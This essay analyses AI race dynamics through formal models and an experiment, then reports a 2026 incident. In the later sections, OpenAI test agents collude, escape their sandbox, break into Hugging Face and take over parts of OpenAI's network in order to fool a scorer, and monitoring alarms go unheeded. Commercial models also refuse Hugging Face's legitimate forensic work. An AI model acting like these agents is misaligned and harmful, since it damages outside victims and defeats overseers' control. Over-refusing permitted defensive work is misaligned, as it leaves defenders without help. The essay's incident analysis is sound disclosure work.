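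A law would reduce dependence on the leader's goodwill. Amodei, the most prominent supporter of a careful leader, proposes that regulators be able to block both the release of a model and its training or use inside a company. This is the kind of authority on which the previous view relies. Asking for it makes his position stronger, but he also concedes that a leader's carefulness is not enough. Developers may resist such rules. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

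Relying on a careful leader also offers little protection against the leader itself, since one that is very careful about accidents might see nothing wrong with keeping its power. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which is one reason he wanted the United States to win. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

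### The three dangers of racing for a lead

Trying to gain a long lead may itself start or speed up a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that in such a race, the United States could lose or provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to secure a lead could prompt China to start racing and later overtake the United States.

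A race could lead to war in several ways. States might automate decisions about nuclear weapons to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A frightened rival might also launch a preventive attack, though Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he would have the leader slow down at that point so that engineers could check the system, which would also give a rival more time to attack.

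Racing creates a danger of losing control because it undermines safety work. Developers have less time for it, move money and people elsewhere, keep more secrets and find it harder to cooperate with researchers in the other country. Even responsible developers disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues also question whether the American government would use a lead to work on safety. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

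Supporters can reply that a leader can lengthen its lead without speeding up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have much more computing power than China and mainly need to avoid wasting that advantage. Export controls slow the rival without making the leader hurry, though they may still provoke the rival. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "the Chinese won't pause", so the United States can't either. Each government can cite the other as a reason to keep going.

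Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leader share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. Sharing would also limit the damage if the leader misjudged its lead. In the earlier example, a leader overtaken after 3 months could give its rival the results of 3 months of safety work. The rival might ignore the results if using them would slow it down, and the leader would have to leave out any that also made AI more capable.

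### Whether a laggard helps by pausing

A laggard can give the leader more time by stopping. Suppose the leader is 3 months ahead and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent, falling by one percentage point for each month the leader spends on safety. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader can spend 3 months on safety, which lowers the chance to 17 per cent. If the laggard stops for 6 months, the leader can spend 9 months, which lowers it to 11 per cent.

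A laggard that is certain to lose should prefer to lose safely, unless it considers the leader's victory as bad as a catastrophe. A laggard that could still win gives up that chance by pausing. Suppose it values its own victory at 100, the leader's at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 89 per cent when it pauses and 83 per cent when it races, pausing is worth 0.89 × 40, or about 36. Racing with a 5 per cent chance of victory, provided that no catastrophe occurs, is worth 0.83 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40), also about 36. With these values, the laggard should pause only if its chance of winning is below about 5 per cent.

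| Value to the laggard of the leader's victory | The laggard should pause if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 80 | 29 per cent |
| 40 | 5 per cent |
| 0 | It should not pause |

The leader can make a pause more attractive by promising to treat the loser well, if the laggard believes the promise. The leader must also be able to verify that the laggard has stopped, and to restart before the laggard overtakes it. Even then, the laggard gains nothing if the leader uses the extra months to build faster.

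These conditions are hard to meet in the present race. Several companies are within months of the leader, and all of them would have to stop, but few would put their chances of winning as low as 5 per cent. Chinese developers are further behind, but they can earn money from a second-best model, so comparing only winning with losing leaves out much of what a pause would cost them. A laggard that closed its research would also be less able to find faults in the leader's models. It would do better to stop training more capable systems but keep the researchers who look for those faults.

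A pause by the laggard is most useful when the gap is moderate. If the leader is 12 months ahead and needs 4 months for safety work, it can do that work whatever the laggard does. If the two are level, neither has a reason to concede. With a moderate gap, the laggard may be too far behind to expect to win but close enough to make the leader hurry.

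## Whether a wider gap makes a race safer: models and an experiment

The examples so far mostly relied on assumptions about how careful each competitor would be. In formal models of races, this follows from what the competitors want. The models differ on whether a race is safer when the leader is far ahead, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about what a competitor can gain by being careless.

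### Two teams and a disaster that nobody can correct

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

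A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team's enmity, e, is how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a shared disaster. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The laggard that valued its own victory at 100 and the leader's at 40 had an enmity of 0.6.

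Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can overtake only by giving up more safety than the leader does, enough to make up for the capability it lacks. If the leader chooses s, the laggard has to go just below s − Δ. It therefore compares two payoffs:

staying behind = (1 − e) × s

overtaking = s − Δ

Staying behind is at least as good if s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses the highest level that does not tempt the laggard:

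s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

disaster risk = 1 − s

This matches the paper's result and is the safest outcome in which the leader wins. Riskier outcomes are also stable, because a laggard that loses anyway gives up nothing by threatening to be reckless, and the leader has to stay ahead of it.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. The laggard would then get a payoff of 0.05 whether or not it overtook. If the lead grows to 0.6, the risk falls to 25 per cent, and it disappears once the lead reaches 0.8. In this model a wider gap makes the race safer, as supporters of a careful leader would expect. But the leader takes precautions because its lead allows it to, not because it is careful by nature. It has the same preferences as the laggard.

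Halving the enmity e raises s as much as doubling the lead Δ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a promise by every competitor to give away part of its profits if it wins. Suppose that the winner gives away half, and that the teams consider a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, because the money goes to causes they only partly share. An enmity of 0.8 then works like one of 0.5, and at a lead of 0.2 the risk drops from 75 to 60 per cent. If the winner gives away 80 per cent, the risk drops to 15 per cent. The promise reduces risk without a longer lead, but only if every competitor believes that the winner will pay.

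The model also assumes that nobody can correct a disaster. Bova and colleagues point out that the model can still cover a disaster from which society eventually recovers, for instance after a complete ban on the technology, as long as every competitor loses its whole stake.

### Adding a chance of rescue

Suppose instead that others, such as close followers or governments, manage to correct a disaster with probability c. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, and the extension that follows is not theirs. It assumes that a corrected disaster ends as well as a success would have, so the winner keeps its prize. Then:

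chance of a good outcome = c + (1 − c) × s

The laggard now stays behind only if

(1 − e) × [c + (1 − c)s] ≥ c + (1 − c)(s − Δ)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e − c/(1 − c). The leader always has another option, which is to set its safety equal to its lead. The laggard cannot then overtake, because its own safety can't go below 0. So in the safest outcome where the leader wins, s is the larger of Δ and Δ/e − c/(1 − c), up to the maximum of 1.

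The table shows what happens with an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2.

| Chance that others correct a disaster | Leader's safety | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 40% |
| 23% | 0.20 | 38% |
| 37.5% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 68% |

A small chance that others can correct a disaster makes the race more dangerous. If others may repair the damage, a laggard that abandons its precautions adds less to the risk, and the prize it would win is more likely to survive. Overtaking becomes more tempting, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front. While the chance of correction is small, the competitors give up more safety than correction adds. Once others can correct more than about 23 per cent of disasters, the laggard cannot overtake even by abandoning every precaution. The leader then has no reason to lower its safety below 0.20, so any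 further improvement in correction makes the world safer. But the world is better off than with no correction only if others can correct more than 37.5 per cent of disasters.

The size of the lead also matters. If the leader is ahead by 0.6 instead of 0.2, it stays completely safe until the chance of rescue exceeds a third.

Relying on close followers to correct the leader's mistakes means accepting a narrow gap, and the extension gives an idea of how often they would have to succeed. At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.6 gives a 75 per cent chance of a good outcome even without any correction. With a lead of 0.2, others would have to correct about 69 per cent of disasters to reach the same chance. That may be realistic for a break-in like July's, but not for mistakes that resist containment.

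A small chance of rescue does harm only if the winner keeps its prize after others have corrected its disaster. If the winner instead ends up no better off than the loser, then with the numbers in the table, a 20 per cent chance of rescue gives a 55 per cent chance of a good outcome instead of 40, which is better than with no rescue. The effect of rescue on safety therefore depends on what happens to the developer afterward, as well as on whether anyone can repair the damage.

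### Risk compensation

The laggard's behavior in this extension is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act less dangerous. Risk compensation is more familiar from safeguards that prevent accidents. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model in which companies choose between safer AI and more capable AI. If researchers discover how to make systems safer at little cost and everybody adopts the discovery, the systems on the market may be as dangerous as before some years later.

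For example, suppose a company accepts a 10 per cent risk of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and the discovery cuts that risk to 5 per cent. If the company changed nothing else, everyone would be safer. But it can now build something more powerful at a risk of 8 per cent, and if its rivals do so, it may feel it has to do the same. The discovery would then have reduced the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 5, and if competition pushed the risk back to 10 per cent, there would be no reduction at all.

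Modeling Cooperation, a research group, compares this with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit. The group thinks competition makes the problem worse for AI. In one version of its model, a safety improvement raises the total risk, but the group considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires very restrictive assumptions.

Risk compensation stops once companies are building the most powerful systems they can. They can't respond to a safety discovery by building more powerful ones, so the discovery reduces risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when companies are reckless, because fairly careful companies still have room to become less careful. The exception would be an improvement that also helps researchers make AI more capable, because companies could then build more powerful systems. In the extension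 above, more rescue likewise helps once the laggard has no more precautions to abandon.

These results don't show that safety research or disaster preparation is wasted, because they describe invented companies that calculate perfectly. Nobody has measured how much less careful AI developers become when they expect others to repair the damage. A regulator could also prevent the effect by holding companies to their earlier level of performance or risk.

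### Laggards that gamble

Besides threatening to overtake the leader, a laggard can use a dangerous technology in the hope of jumping ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse when states deploy a new technology before they know how to reduce its risks, which also fall on other states.

In this model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Catching up then raises the shared risk, because one more state is willing to use something dangerous. If the competitors are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners while still behind, as a gamble for advantage. In that case catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

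A hostile laggard might gamble when it is close behind but stop once it is level. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laggard values its own victory at 100 and a disaster at 0, and the gamble carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A hostile laggard values the leader's victory at 10, while a moderate laggard values it at 80.

| Laggard | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if it gambles and avoids disaster | Value of being careful | Value of gambling |
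|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, far behind | 1% | 3% | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Hostile, close behind | 10% | 40% | 19 | 36.8 |
| Hostile, level | 50% | 60% | 55 | 51.2 |
| Moderate, close behind | 10% | 40% | 82 | 70.4 |

Only a hostile laggard close behind the leader gambles. For one far behind, the gamble offers too little chance of victory to justify the danger, and one level with the leader has too much to lose. A moderate laggard doesn't gamble because it would be almost as happy for the leader to win.

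In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap never increases the risk. Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that it can when the competitors are hostile. The most dangerous laggard may then be one that is close enough to hope to win, but too far behind to do so without taking extra risks. A leader that wants less risk could try to widen the gap or let the laggard catch up. Widening the gap may be difficult, since it could first pass through the range in which the laggard takes those risks.

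The leader could also reward the laggard for not gambling. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being in front are high, it prevents a race only if the gap is within a certain range. That seems plausible, since a leader far ahead has little reason to share anything, and a laggard that is nearly level may expect to gain more from racing than from the shared discoveries.

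### More competitors, and competitors that cannot get ahead

If capabilities are random, a race with more teams usually has a smaller gap between the best two. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and enmity is 0.8. The average gap is then 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five, and by Armstrong and colleagues' formula the average risk of disaster rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent. This is a reason to have fewer developers, separate from the concern that each one can make its own mistakes.

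Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers help in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

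In some models, close competition is not dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule limits how much computing power each can use to make AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model estimates how much a common rule would change them.

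Gan then asks what would happen if every lab published all its discoveries about capability immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, so none would gain by rushing, and all would slow down to the pace of the common rule. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two hostile teams with no gap between them take no precautions, and disaster is certain. The outcomes differ because those teams can still get ahead by taking fewer precautions, whereas publishing everything keeps Gan's labs level whatever they do.

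The danger therefore seems to depend less on the size of the gap than on how easily carelessness can change who is ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) supports this, finding that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of the ideal. Developers publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also informs foreign rivals that may not slow down. Open-weight models are at least four months behind the best closed ones, so the leader still has a lead worth racing for. In the model, restraint by a single lab also achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because the other two slow down only partly.

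### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a severe catastrophe won't slow competitors down if it would hurt all of them equally. Suppose that whoever deploys first causes a catastrophe with a probability of 30 per cent, and that each competitor loses 1,000 if it happens. A competitor that deploys first expects to lose 300 this way. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it also expects to lose 300. Because the expected loss is the same either way, however large the loss from a catastrophe, only the prize for being first affects the decision.

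Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss. The region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments become expected losses but competitors still go ahead with them. Tan also expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race, since they don't change the prize. People would then survive the leader's first serious mistake and have a second chance, but the competitors would carry on as before.

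The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting makes the rival more likely to wait too, the two expected losses are no longer equal, and the larger the possible catastrophe, the stronger the reason to hold back. Tan accepts that this can happen before a race begins and cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan's model applies once the race is under way and each side assumes that the other is accelerating. A small disaster could matter by changing that assumption, for instance if both governments responded by letting inspectors in. Tan's own remedies are to share the prize and to heavily penalize whoever deploys unsafely for the consequences.

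### Competitors that can see each other stop

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors choose once and cannot react to one another. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model competitors who can react. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower race if their competitors slowed down too. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would all slow down without government involvement.

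*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the more capable firm gets beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which normally grows as that firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

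Suppose the profits of two equally advanced firms grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and by 4 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research. If going beyond safe limits brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping to the slower pace once that risk exceeds 6 per cent a year. But each may still race, because a firm gains more when it develops alone than when its rival develops too.

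Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they pace themselves, because each would rather slow down than face the danger of a permanent race. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but it does not rule out a race, even when it advances almost as fast as the firms.

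In the slower pattern, a firm that is ahead goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then waits until either safety research or its rival has caught up. The laggard races the whole time, but this adds no danger because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. This picture of laggards is more favourable than MIRI's. It is realistic if the main danger lies in reaching new capabilities, but not if each developer can make its own mistake with capabilities that others already have.

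*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can never resume developing a technology once they stop. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends when development does, and the firms keep the profits from what they have built. A firm with no competitor would continue while its profits grew by a larger percentage than the risk it took. For example, it would continue if another month of work raised profits by 3 per cent and carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, but stop if the gain fell below 2 per cent. Two firms would develop the technology at least that far, and possibly further, because a rival's progress can make advancing more profitable.

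There is still an upper limit if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, because a firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other would continue whatever happened, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then eventually certain. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never. Slightly faster detection can then make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

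These results conflict with another finding of Armstrong and colleagues, that teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. For the two teams in the earlier example, whose capabilities range up to 0.6, the average risk is 75 per cent if both know everything and 62.5 per cent if neither knows even its own capability. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing more can raise or lower the risk, since competitors take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart and become reckless if they learn they are close.

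The two sides of this disagreement concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can increase the temptation to rush, but it is safer to stop when you know that a rival has stopped. It may be hard to show that a developer has stopped without also revealing how capable it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Leading developers already use some models internally for weeks before they announce them.

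In both papers, a disaster ends all profits permanently and nobody can repair it, although a pause can be temporary in the first. The papers therefore describe how competitors might avoid an irreversible mistake, but not how they would behave if weaker actors could correct mistakes.

### What people did in an experimental race

All these results assume that competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time, and each could see the other's previous choice and position. The table shows the points a participant earned in a round.

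| Participant's choice | Points if the opponent chose Safe | Points if the opponent chose Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race took nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who were level shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60 per cent, had a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

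Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later.

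The rules may explain why even the highest risk did not deter people much. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 points. A single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize and, when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so a player who makes one can expect about 99 points. Carelessness had a decisive effect on who won, which is also what makes races dangerous in the models.

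After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. In their fullest analysis, when the two players were level and the participant had chosen Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it later too.

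The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.113 in a version of the analysis that did not take the first round into account. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

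Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour in this race, because the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the opponent. Everyone who was behind had therefore been the safer player. Those who then switched to Unsafe may have feared losing, wanted to retaliate, or come to see Unsafe as normal because the opponent chose it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they did not plan their analysis in advance and that it does not establish causes.

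The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that laggards cut corners, and gives somewhat better support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. The players were individuals in a short two-sided game, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and they did not answer to a board, a regulator or the public. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the loser of the race faced no risk of one. When a developer endangers everybody, some people might be more careful for the sake of others, and some might be less careful because others bear most of the loss. The players also had no way to repair a setback, so the experiment could not show whether the prospect of rescue makes people more reckless.

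## Whether outsiders learn of a mistake in time: the AI incidents of 2026

In formal models, competitors usually know at once that a disaster has happened. In 2026, however, AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) entered computer systems whose owners did not find out for months. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case, because both companies involved and a team of outside researchers published accounts of it.

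### What Hugging Face managed alone

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or the open internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and got out onto the internet. On Saturday, 11 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in its software and login details that people had accidentally left public.

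Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help. It uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and a combination of signals raised the alarm. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk in which co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the security team first saw many simultaneous attempts. Some were clumsy, but so many at once did not look like the work of a human. The response may still have been slow at first. The agents moved through several systems over the weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

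The company then closed the flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Wolf said that nothing critical was stolen, but this may understate the loss, since the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August lists four private collections of source code among the agents' downloads.

It is also unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterward. About 700 agents had joined it by then. The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face locked the agents out, so the case does not show that the company could have held them off for another week.

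### Why commercial models refused the forensic work

To find out what the agents had taken, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models offered over the internet, but the providers' safety systems blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. A safety filter relies mainly on what a user sends, so it can't reliably distinguish an investigator from a criminal when both paste in the same malicious program and ask what it does.

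Wolf said the company tried several models before it switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai. The analysis then took hours. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, no outside provider could block the work, and the stolen credentials in the records stayed within the company. It could also have trained the model further for the task. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs the agents had left on an outside service they used to run code.

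This is good evidence that close followers can help repair a leader's mistakes. A model about six months behind the frontier was good enough to investigate an attack led by an unreleased OpenAI model. The alarm had already sounded before the refusals, so they delayed the explanation of the attack more than its discovery. But they restrained only the defender, because OpenAI had switched off many of its models' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face nevertheless says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

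One remedy is to vet defenders in advance and give them models that refuse less. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. If vetting takes five days and an intrusion lasts two and a half, a victim that applies on the first day gets access too late. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material, which implies testing them on such material beforehand. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house, which is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a hospital or a town council.

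### How the two companies traced the attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public and the police about the intrusion, but it still did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI read the disclosure and, as a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a different incident, in which agents in the same kind of test had taken over parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

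Until that exchange, Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had not connected its own logs with the attack in the news. Tracing the attack also took some luck, because agents that were still attacking set off the alarm. If they had all stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alarm, without having to be persuaded, because its agents were attacking OpenAI itself. It did not yet know that they had also attacked others. A leader whose mistake harmed only others would have less reason to act quickly.

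Containing the agents at their source took longer than locking them out of Hugging Face:

| Days after the agents entered Hugging Face | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Hugging Face had removed them from its systems and told the public |
| 8 | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 12 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible |
| 14 | OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model |
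| 18 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face could protect itself within days, but it could not help the agents' other possible victims for at least three more days. If the harm had spread irreversibly within a week, Hugging Face's success in defending itself would not have prevented that.

### Alarms that only the developer could hear

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. One agent first messaged another on 12 May, and on 26 May agents reached the internet and used the published credentials of Hugging Face users to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. If someone at OpenAI had examined the logs that day and called Hugging Face, the warning would have come 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity is connected with the July attack, but learning of it would have shown Hugging Face what such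 agents could do.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the shared messages, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
| 27 June | An alarm about agents scanning the internal network | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
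| 19 July | An alarm about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot | The run continued for about two hours |

In June and early July, OpenAI noticed that something was wrong but did not grasp how serious it was. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

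OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The September case suggests that an alert may not be enough. According to a lawsuit by the state of California, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI's systems detected the agent within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued until human reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI had said it was working on a system that ends a test if staff do not answer an alarm quickly. Faster detection does little to meet the time condition if a person must still decide to act.

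Outsiders could not have acted on any of these alarms, because only OpenAI's staff received them. A rule requiring developers to tell possible victims about any escape, even one that seemed harmless, would have changed that. It would also produce many unnecessary warnings, and companies that receive too many may stop reading them.

### What invited investigators and prosecutors could find out

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days. They said their data had gaps, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 complete records of what agents did and reasoned, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

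They used this material to correct a mistake about the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from its own evidence that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's July announcement gave the same explanation. But the agents' messages show that within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the answers. They thought the automatic scorer might check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, the scorer made no such check.

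The explanations call for different repairs. Somebody who believed the first might hide the answers better, but that would have done nothing about agents that already had them. A more promising repair is to stop giving agents impossible tasks and stop rewarding them for appearing to succeed. According to Forlini, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22 per cent. Only the developer can change the tasks, and outsiders could learn the motive only from the developer's records.

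The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the later takeover of its own network. It could remove anything from their report that was not already public, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had contained more than 100. They say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their wording and emphasis, though they stand by their conclusions. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

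The material was also too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A laggard or small regulator that obtained a leader's logs would have the same problem and would need a good model of its own to read them.

The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to track all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data. If companies agreed, outsiders would no longer depend on what a developer decides to show them after an incident.

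Governments can demand records instead of waiting for an invitation, but that has not yet worked well. Even prosecutors may start with a poor idea of what happened. Fifteen American states jointly asked OpenAI for more transparency, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as "released" in July. OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model, which only a few of its staff used.

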